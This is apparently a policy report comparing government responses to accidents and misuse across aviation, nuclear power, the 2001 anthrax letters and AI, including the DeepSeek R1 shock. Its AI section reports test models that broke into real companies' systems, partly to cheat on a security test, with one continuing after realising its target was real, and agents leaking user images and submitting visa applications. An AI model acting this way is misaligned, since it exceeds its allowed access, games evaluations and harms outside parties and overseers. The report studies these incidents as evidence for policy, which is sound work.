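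The part of Executive Order 14409 most relevant to PHP is the Treasury's clearinghouse, which is supposed to coordinate repairs of this kind. If attackers had struck before the repairs were in place, officials would have had good reason to strengthen the clearinghouse or to require operators of important websites to install urgent fixes.

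## Would a serious AI accident lead to restriction or to state control?

The PHP flaws were dangerous because attackers might have used them. After an AI accident, officials would have no enemy to punish, so they would be more likely to blame the developer or the technology. After serious accidents in other industries, governments usually changed who supervised the industry. They slowed the technology less often, and they rarely took over a company.

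### Air travel and nuclear power

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were in airspace where controllers were not responsible for keeping planes apart. In August 1958, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, with authority over civilian and military use of airspace. The airlines stayed private, and Pan Am began flying passenger jets across the Atlantic that October.

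The collision was only part of the reason for the new agency. Four months before it happened, President Eisenhower had asked Edward Curtis, a Kodak executive, to plan better air traffic facilities. Curtis recommended an independent agency in 1957, and two more collisions between military jets and airliners in the spring of 1958 helped persuade Congress to create it.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, and studies have not clearly linked any deaths to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year, then demanded better training, equipment and emergency plans. The power companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and grade every American plant. Companies take the grades seriously because they affect insurance premiums and the federal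 regulator can still shut a plant whose problems the industry fails to correct.

The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and its radiation later caused many cancers. The Soviet state already owned the plant, so it had no company to take over. It moved nuclear power to a new ministry, modified other reactors of the same design and restarted Chernobyl's three undamaged reactors, the last of which ran until 2000. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. France, which got about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, kept building reactors.

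Countries also made different choices after March 2011, when a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Germany's government, which had extended the lives of its reactors only months before, shut eight of the 17 and set dates for closing the rest. China suspended approvals for new plants for about a year and a half, then resumed them. In Japan, every reactor was offline by May 2012, and the government created a more independent regulator.

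The Japanese government also took majority control of Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima, by investing 1 trillion yen, then about $12.5 billion. Tepco could not have compensated the victims and cleaned up the site without help. State ownership therefore increased while nuclear power in Japan almost stopped.

### When does an accident slow a technology?

The number of deaths in an accident is a poor guide to how it will affect a technology's growth. Air travel grew after a crash that killed 128 people, while Three Mile Island, which did not clearly kill anyone, helped end a generation of American reactor building.

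Power companies in the United States had already been canceling reactors since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Stricter rules after 1979 made the remaining projects more expensive. The accident mainly hurt future orders. Companies still finished many reactors that they had already started, and the number in operation rose from about 70 to more than 110 by 1990.

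The response also depends on whether people can do without the technology. Germany had coal, gas, growing renewable power and a large antinuclear movement, while France had far fewer alternatives to nuclear power. When experts know an affordable fix, a government can improve supervision and let the industry continue. Aviation officials, for example, knew that radar and more controllers would prevent most midair collisions.

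AI resembles aviation in the 1950s in its rapid growth and heavy investment, but public opinion is less friendly. A June 2026 survey, cited in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. There is also no agreed fix for the problems an AI accident might expose. The center expects it to take years to make computer security strong enough to reliably contain the most capable models.

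### Test models that broke into real systems

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its models were responsible. It called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released, were taking a security test and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on it. Nobody had told them to do this, and the company took several days to notice. The models also broke into other companies.

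OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three organizations, starting in April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It had reached two of the organizations by then, and neither had noticed the break-in. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

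Anthropic mainly blamed a mistake in the test setup. It had told the models they had no internet access when they did. That explains why they attacked real targets at first, but one model continued after recognizing that its target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it realized this.

Meta disclosed a similar break-in on August 5. Meta and Anthropic had used the same outside testing firm, Irregular, which said both incidents had the same cause and denied that Meta's model had escaped a sealed environment, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test that Irregular ran. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Gemini stopped each time it found that the company was real.

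More cases at OpenAI emerged in late September. Its agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some US government sites. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were by then examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, and some came from tests meant to provoke bad behavior.

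The incidents caused no known deaths and little known damage. Like the Three Mile Island accident, they were alarming mainly because they showed how poorly the operators understood and controlled their own systems.

### Talks and bills

The White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures by August 5, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Officials would have been talking to the companies anyway, because Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register in June, had given them 60 days to set up a voluntary review of new models. The break-ins may still have changed what the two sides discussed. Reviewing models before their release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

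Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to the Center for AI Safety, it would also let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give officials power over the kind of testing that went wrong in July.

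The Frontier Act's sponsors took it from a broader bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), although its timing makes it look like a response to the incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan had already released a draft of national AI rules on June 4. The incidents gave the sponsors a better argument for a plan they already had, much as the collisions of the 1950s strengthened the case for Curtis's agency.

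The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. It addresses the summer's problem, when OpenAI could not stop an attack it had not noticed, but a switch would not have helped until someone noticed the attack. Neither bill would put the government in charge of building AI.

The response to individual incidents was quicker but weaker. Two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with questions about the company's safeguards (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). Passing a law was harder. By September 17, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

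### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised stronger internal controls, independent audits of those controls, and a board committee at each company to review the findings. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) and promised the same day that he would never stifle AI.

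The incidents were probably a major cause of the accord. It came days after the new revelations about OpenAI, and it covers unintended access to outside systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But Trump also wanted to calm opposition to data centers, which the executives discussed at the same meeting. The companies had already taken or promised some of the measures in the accord. The incidents therefore led to a public commitment but gave the government little new power.

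The accord resembles the nuclear industry's self-policing after Three Mile Island, but it lacks the backing of a regulator that can shut down an operator. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites legal scholar Gabriel Weil's argument that private inspectors have a reason to grade leniently when developers pay them.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, a federal official who now helps lead AI policy, believes securities law can supply much of the missing pressure. A board that received a bad audit and hid it from investors could face lawsuits. However, such suits protect shareholders, while the victims of the summer's break-ins were other companies and their customers. OpenAI had also just postponed its stock market listing, as Basu reported, so it faced less shareholder scrutiny than a listed company would.

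### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chairman of the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders he named are Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who had opposed Anthropic in the contract dispute. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

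The group adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day term that ends in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about break-ins and other failures, Stan reported. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

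The incidents' clearest effect on the government is the reporting system. Companies had decided for themselves when to disclose their failures, and officials now wanted to know sooner. If the system works, the government will gain only the lowest degree of control.

The group's other recommendations may depend on which faction wins. Curi reported that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had privately encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews. David Sacks and Michael worry that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. Sacks also sits on the task force, according to Ruberry, so the group itself is divided. Kupor said that everyone agreed on the main point, "we need to win". He also said that fixed rules would quickly become outdated, and mentioned dividing AI regulation among several agencies as one possible outcome, which would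 be far from a single national project.

### A British call for human control

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents.

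The incidents may have contributed to the part of the proposal about disclosure. But Burnham's main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, which none of the summer's disclosures described. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The proposal therefore puts no new limit on developers for now.

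### The argument for restriction

An accident could make restriction more likely because it would undermine developers' claim that they can control what they build. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI capabilities are advancing much faster than computer security, so more models will escape unless companies slow down. No company wants to slow down alone and lose to its rivals. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. Their main concern was AI that could automate AI research, but the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier made losing control seem less hypothetical.

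The US government did not follow this advice and imposed no new limit on training after the disclosures, even though it had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June. This was partly because officials could use export controls against Fable, but have no simple way under existing law to stop an American company from testing its own model. Trump's priorities also mattered. He described AI as a race with China that would have no second place.

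In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and halted the release of a new model. Mills's report links the pause directly to the incidents, so an accident can slow development without a government order. But a company can decide when to end a pause it imposed on itself, and its competitors need not join in.

State governments have also begun to limit AI's growth for other reasons. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centers. Residents near such sites mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise. If this opposition grows, an accident could add to the restrictions states are already imposing, as Three Mile Island added to the nuclear industry's existing troubles.

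### The argument for centralization

The opposite view is that private companies cannot safely handle systems this dangerous, so the work should move to a secure government site. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument about the threat from spies, and the summer's incidents gave it new support. OpenAI did not notice for days that its models were loose on the internet. Anthropic had to search months of records to find its own break-ins. A government could build isolated test sites with trained guards and its own networks, as it has for nuclear weapons, and could pay for precautions that a company racing its competitors might skip.

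However, a government laboratory had an accident that same summer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Britain's state-run AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The model did not escape from a sealed site, because the institute had deliberately given it internet access. But the institute failed to keep it within the limits of the test, and public ownership did not prevent that failure.

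Centralized testing can also spread one mistake across several developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google had all relied on Irregular for the tests that went wrong. A single national laboratory would have more money and authority than a contractor, but all its tests would depend on the same staff and procedures.

Secrecy helps protect a model from thieves, but it also makes accidents harder to learn from. In 1975 a Soviet reactor near Leningrad showed some of the same dangerous behavior that later destroyed the one at Chernobyl, but the operators there did not get a proper warning. In 2026 OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar failures and find them. A classified project might have kept the first break-in secret, at least until the victim discovered who was responsible.

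None of the American measures that followed the disclosures would put AI development under government control. The incidents gave officials reasons both to restrict companies and to replace them, but officials mostly asked for audits and earlier warnings. These responses are limited evidence about a more serious accident, because a government might tolerate a few break-ins but not a disaster.

### What might a lethal accident change?

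Deaths would make it much harder to leave supervision to the companies, but the response would depend on what had failed. If a hospital's AI system gave patients the wrong doses, officials could withdraw that product and tighten the rules for medical AI while leaving the rest of the industry alone. If an unreleased model escaped from a test and shut down a hospital, officials would have a stronger reason to control what happens inside the labs. The most likely route from a lethal accident to restriction is that Congress takes up the Frontier Act's power to suspend internal use, which it could do quickly because the text already exists.

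Public support for such measures is hard to predict. The June survey on the speed of AI and the ITIF poll of February 2026 both came before the July disclosures. In the ITIF poll, more people opposed than favored using emergency laws against AI companies. People who are uneasy about the speed of AI may not trust the government to run it.

A takeover would be more plausible if the accident left a company unable to pay for the damage while hospitals, banks or the military still depended on its models. Tepco was in roughly that position after Fukushima. AI companies' size makes them less likely to run out of money. OpenAI, for example, was seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But investors could leave quickly if damage claims were large and the government had suspended the company's main products.

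State ownership could then change the government's interests. Japan's plan for recovering the money it spent on Tepco relied partly on the company restarting reactors. A US government that rescued an AI developer might at first stop the developer's riskiest work, then want it to resume so that the company could repay taxpayers or serve the military. If officials also set the company's research goals, the rescue could become a state AGI program.

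Competition with China would push the United States toward an early restart. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could help an American president explain an accident to Beijing before Chinese leaders mistook it for an attack, but it would not stop Chinese labs from training new models while American labs were shut down.

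## What do the 2001 anthrax letters show about responses to misuse?

After a deliberate attack, officials can act against the attacker, the technology or both. The closest precedent for a biological attack planned with AI help is the mailing of anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in the fall of 2001. The US government then restricted who could handle dangerous germs, but it also spent billions of dollars on research that required more people to handle them.

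### The letters and the investigation

Two letters postmarked September 18, 2001, a week after the September 11 attacks, went to NBC News and the *New York Post*. Two more, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Each contained powdered anthrax spores, the dormant form of the bacterium, and a photocopied note with the words "Death to America". At least 22 people fell ill and five died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and a mail center in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

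Some people quickly suspected Iraq, which had made anthrax weapons. On October 25, newspapers quoted experts who believed the spores had a coating that only a government-backed laboratory in the United States, the former Soviet Union or Iraq could have produced. The White House spokesman replied the next day that a microbiologist with a doctorate could have done it (Whitehair, *U.S. Under Anthrax Attack; Bioterror Source Unknown*). An Army general ruled out bentonite, a clay associated with Iraqi anthrax, because tests had found no aluminum, according to the US government-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Officials also told the Los Angeles Times that they had seen no link to Iraq (*Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions*).

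Investigators looked into more than 1,000 people. In 2002 Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, came under public suspicion. The FBI later cleared him, and the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million. By 2007, genetic tests had led the FBI to a flask of spores at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines there, had created and maintained the batch. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and the case never went to trial. In August officials announced that he had carried out the attacks alone. They pointed out that he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing and could not explain why.

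The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the genetic evidence weaker than prosecutors had suggested. The results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another batch, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The council's committee of scientists also could not determine how much skill the attacker needed. Making the powder might have taken as little as two or three days or as long as several months.

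The National Academies committee did not examine the rest of the evidence, such as Ivins's emails and working hours, and its report *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) emphasizes that the committee took no position on his guilt. Ivins remains the most likely attacker, but the case against him depends heavily on circumstantial evidence. By the time the FBI blamed an American insider, the government had spent almost seven years building defenses against foreign states and terrorists.

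### New rules and new laboratories

Since 1997, American laboratories had had to register to send certain dangerous germs to one another, but not to keep them. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed on October 26, 2001, made it a crime for some people, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a serious offense, to possess these germs. In 2002 Congress required laboratories to register if they kept or used them, and required the FBI to check everyone with access, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). The rules still apply, and officials denied access to 18 people in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025).

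Spending grew just as quickly. *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2007) puts the federal total, including military programs, at $1.3 billion in fiscal 2001 and $5.0 billion in fiscal 2002. The Department of Health and Human Services' share rose from $324 million to almost $3 billion in that year. An official chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*, has similar figures for the department and shows about $4 billion a year by 2005. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts civilian programs alone at $78.8 billion from fiscal 2001 through the proposed budget for 2014.

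The September 11 attacks would probably have increased this spending even without the letters. But a ninefold rise in the health department's biodefense budget is hard to explain without an actual biological attack.

In 2004 Congress passed the Project BioShield Act because drug companies saw little profit in treating diseases that almost nobody catches. The law lets the government promise to buy a vaccine or drug up to ten years before it is ready, and pay up to half the contract's value as the company reaches agreed milestones. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for the first ten years. The health department committed about $3.3 billion of it to 12 products, and Congress moved most of the rest to earlier-stage research and flu preparedness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. The first contract promised VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of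 a new anthrax vaccine. The government canceled it in 2006 after the company missed a milestone.

The government also paid for many new high-containment laboratories, which have special ventilation and controlled entry to keep germs from escaping. Biosafety level 3 laboratories handle germs such as anthrax, and level 4 laboratories handle the most dangerous, such as Ebola. The number of registered level 3 laboratories working with germs that threaten people rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, though no comparable count exists for 2001. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* report (2013) traces the expansion to the 1990s but finds that it sped up after the letters.

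Restricting access to germs and expanding the defense program met different needs. The new rules could keep germs away from some dangerous people, but protecting people once an attack had begun required vaccines and drugs. Scientists test an anthrax vaccine by exposing vaccinated animals to live spores, so a larger defense program needed more spores, more secure rooms and more trained staff. The government decided who could work in the field, made the field grow faster, and directed much of the work as its main funder and customer, all without taking over a drug company.

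### Did the expansion make the country safer?

The US government responded to the attacks by enlarging its biodefense program, and if the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker came from inside that program. Prosecutors believed Ivins had feared the end of his vaccine research, which they said "was suddenly rejuvenated" after the attacks, so the response may have given the attacker what he wanted.

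The number of people with approved access to listed germs rose from 8,335 in 2004 to 10,365 in 2008. GAO found that no federal agency was responsible for assessing the total risk, and none knew how many level 3 laboratories the country had. The FBI mostly checks for records such as criminal convictions and involuntary psychiatric commitments, so it may miss a respected scientist who has no such record. Ivins kept his job at the Army institute until 2008. Accidents were another concern. A worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the university did not tell federal officials until 2007.

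Critics also questioned the government's priorities. In 2005 more than 750 scientists signed an open letter complaining that biodefense was drawing research money away from more common diseases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that less than 2 percent of the spending since 2001 had gone to preventing states and terrorists from getting biological weapons.

Defenders of the program can point to the 29 million doses of the existing anthrax vaccine and 24 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine that the government ordered through BioShield. The new vaccine was for people who could not safely take the older smallpox vaccine, and in 2022 it became the main American vaccine against mpox, a related disease. The BioShield Act also allowed officials to authorize unapproved medical products in an emergency, and they used this power for the first Covid-19 vaccines in December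 2020. Sell and Watson found that 88 percent of the proposed 2014 budget was for programs that also had other purposes, such as preparing hospitals for disasters.

Detection was less successful. BioWatch, a network of air samplers in American cities, sometimes raised alarms over harmless bacteria related to the ones it was designed to detect. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service reported that the country still lacked vaccines or treatments for many of the agents the government feared most.

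The added danger was probably smaller than the growth in laboratories suggests. Registered level 3 laboratories more than tripled between 2004 and 2008, but the number of people with access grew by only about a quarter, and an institution could count a single room as a laboratory. The critics' argument about oversight is stronger, because the government could have bought the same vaccines while making one agency responsible for deciding how many laboratories the country needed.

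### Why did Congress nationalize airport screening?

The federal government took over airport screening that same fall, which went further than its response to the letters. Before September 11, airlines paid for the screening and usually hired private contractors. Wages were low, and turnover exceeded 100 percent a year at many large airports. On October 11 the Senate voted 100–0 to make the screeners federal employees. President Bush and the House preferred to keep contractors under federal supervision but gave way, and Bush signed the law on November 19. A year later, the new Transportation Security Administration employed the screeners at every commercial airport except five, which kept contractors as a trial.

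The hijackers had carried short knives, which the rules at the time allowed, so Congress could have dealt with the danger by banning knives, without taking over from the private contractors. But many people no longer trusted those companies, and travelers had to feel safe before they would fly again.

Screening was also easier to take over than vaccine development. It is a routine service, and the government could write the procedures and train the staff within a year. The airlines lost little by giving it up, because it cost them money and earned them nothing. A new vaccine might require several research teams to try different approaches, and scientists and patents are the core of a drug company's business. Public ownership was also not an obvious way to prevent misuse in biodefense, because the government already ran some of the main laboratories, including the one where Ivins worked.

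Frontier AI development is more like vaccine research than airport screening, because few people have the necessary skills and a government could not replace a lab's staff in a year. But some of the work around AI, such as testing models before release or checking who is ordering synthetic DNA, is closer to screening. If a biological attack destroyed trust in private safeguards, Congress could take over those tasks more easily than a whole AI company.

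### How much does AI help a novice?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run in the summer of 2025, that tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work related to making a virus. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. In one group, 77 people had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

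For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that researchers often use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) succeeded.

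The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. For DNA assembly, however, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

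So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a benefit even if AI doubled the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also provided a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

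The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but developers have since released far more capable models. It also provides little evidence about experts, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. The FBI believed the anthrax attacker was an expert, and the trial included no one with similar expertise.

Anthropic has since become more cautious about its own models. It has one risk threshold for models that could help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. The company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the tests behind such judgments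 would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Laboratories that keep anthrax have to satisfy federal inspectors, but Anthropic sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them.

### Would the same response work for AI?

The anthrax case suggests that if attackers used a model to help make a pathogen and people died, the US government would again restrict access and pay for defenses. For example, it could require developers to verify that a user is a qualified biologist before a model answers certain questions. It could also use BioShield contracts to buy vaccines and drugs, which still have few other customers, and to pay AI companies to help design them.

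Restricting access to pathogens would be harder than it was in 2001. Investigators knew of only 15 American and three foreign laboratories with the strain of anthrax in the letters, so they could list nearly everyone with access to it. A person who can build a virus from a published genetic sequence does not need a laboratory sample, so the government would also have to monitor orders for synthetic DNA. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Such screening could stop an attacker whichever AI model the attacker had used.

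The developer of a closed model, such as Claude, can cut off a user and search its records, which might help investigators find an attacker much faster than the FBI did after the 2001 anthrax letters. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control once people have downloaded it, and they can often remove its safeguards. After an attack with such a model, the government could block future releases, which its August framework does not cover. To stop people from misusing existing copies, it would have to control DNA and laboratory equipment.

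Money would also give the government less influence over AI companies than it did over biodefense companies. The makers of anthrax vaccine depended on federal contracts, while AI companies sell to businesses and consumers around the world. BioShield's ten-year budget was small compared with OpenAI's valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Officials could offer AI companies other things they need, such as classified intelligence about attackers or access to secure laboratories for testing. If a company still refused to cooperate, officials would have to use legal powers such as the Defense Production Act.

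A large biodefense program that used AI could become a state AGI program if officials decided that only much more capable AI could design treatments fast enough, and then funded and directed the development of that AI. A contagious virus would make that argument more persuasive than anthrax would, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. But even during Covid-19, which killed more than a million Americans, the government paid private companies to develop vaccines without taking over the companies.

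## What did Washington's reaction to DeepSeek R1 show?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American ones. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", according to NTD's *Trump Says China’s DeepSeek a ‘Wake-Up Call’ for US Tech Companies*. Congress created NASA within ten months of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik in 1957. The US government responded to R1 by tightening controls on chip exports for a few months and keeping DeepSeek off many official devices, but it left the work of staying ahead to private companies.

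### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model, o1, a few months earlier but kept its parameters private. DeepSeek let anyone download and modify R1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes how researchers started with V3, a general model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the training program adjusted it to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely. An early version called R1-Zero learned this way without any human examples of reasoning, and its accuracy on an American high school math competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so DeepSeek used example answers and further training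 to make R1's answers easier to read.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same competition, against 79.2 percent for o1, and the two were almost level in competitive programming. OpenAI's model was better at graduate-level science questions and much better at recalling facts. DeepSeek had therefore caught up with the best reasoning model OpenAI had fully released, but not with its stronger successor, o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024.

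### What did the low cost include?

Much of the alarm came from reports that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million. That figure was for V3, the model R1 was built on. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out salaries and earlier research and experiments. It is also far less than the price of buying the 2,048 chips and the data center to run them.

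DeepSeek first revealed the cost of turning V3 into R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. That figure does not include trial runs with a smaller model on older chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that it came on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

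V3's cost was low but explainable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size should take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had similarly argued in a January 2025 essay that V3's cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs. As the head of a competitor, he had reason to play down the achievement, but the later calculation supports him.

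### From the market shock to the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17 percent and the company lost $589 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a single company. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could train good models cheaply.

Trump told House Republicans that day that DeepSeek was a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also "a positive", because American companies might find the same solution without "spending billions and billions" (Fortune, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*, 2025). David Sacks, then his AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Meyer (2025) thought the administration seemed as surprised as investors were.

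The first restrictions concerned the government's own data. The Navy had already told its personnel not to use DeepSeek. Texas banned it from state devices on January 31, and New York and Virginia followed in February. These bans made sense for DeepSeek's app, which sent users' data to China, but people could also download R1 and run it on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. On January 29, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and stop Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. A narrower House bill in February would have banned DeepSeek from federal devices. Neither passed that year, but the annual defense act in December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

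In April the Commerce Department required a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The next day the House Select Committee on China published a report calling DeepSeek a serious national security threat and accusing it of sending Americans' data to the Chinese government. The committee also demanded answers from Nvidia about DeepSeek's chips (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025)). According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee put the American lead at about three months, rather than the often-cited 18. The committee also considered it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

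The administration reversed the tightening within months. In May it withdrew a rule from Biden's last week in office that would have limited chip sales to most countries. In July it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December it went further with a deal on the more powerful H200.

Trump's AI Action Plan, released on July 23, proposed faster permits for data centers, fewer regulations and better enforcement of the remaining export controls. The part that DeepSeek probably influenced most encouraged American companies to release open-weight models so that other countries would not come to rely on Chinese ones.

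### Which measures were already planned?

Only their timing makes several of these steps look like responses to DeepSeek. On January 21, six days before the crash, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest $500 billion in data centers. Construction at the first site had already begun. He ordered the Action Plan on January 23 and gave his staff 180 days to write it. Officials in the Biden administration had already discussed limits on the H20.

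DeepSeek gave people new evidence for policies they already supported. In March, OpenAI cited R1 in its proposals for the Action Plan as a sign that the American lead was narrow, and asked for relief from state AI laws. The House committee recommended wider export controls, stronger enforcement, and preparation for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

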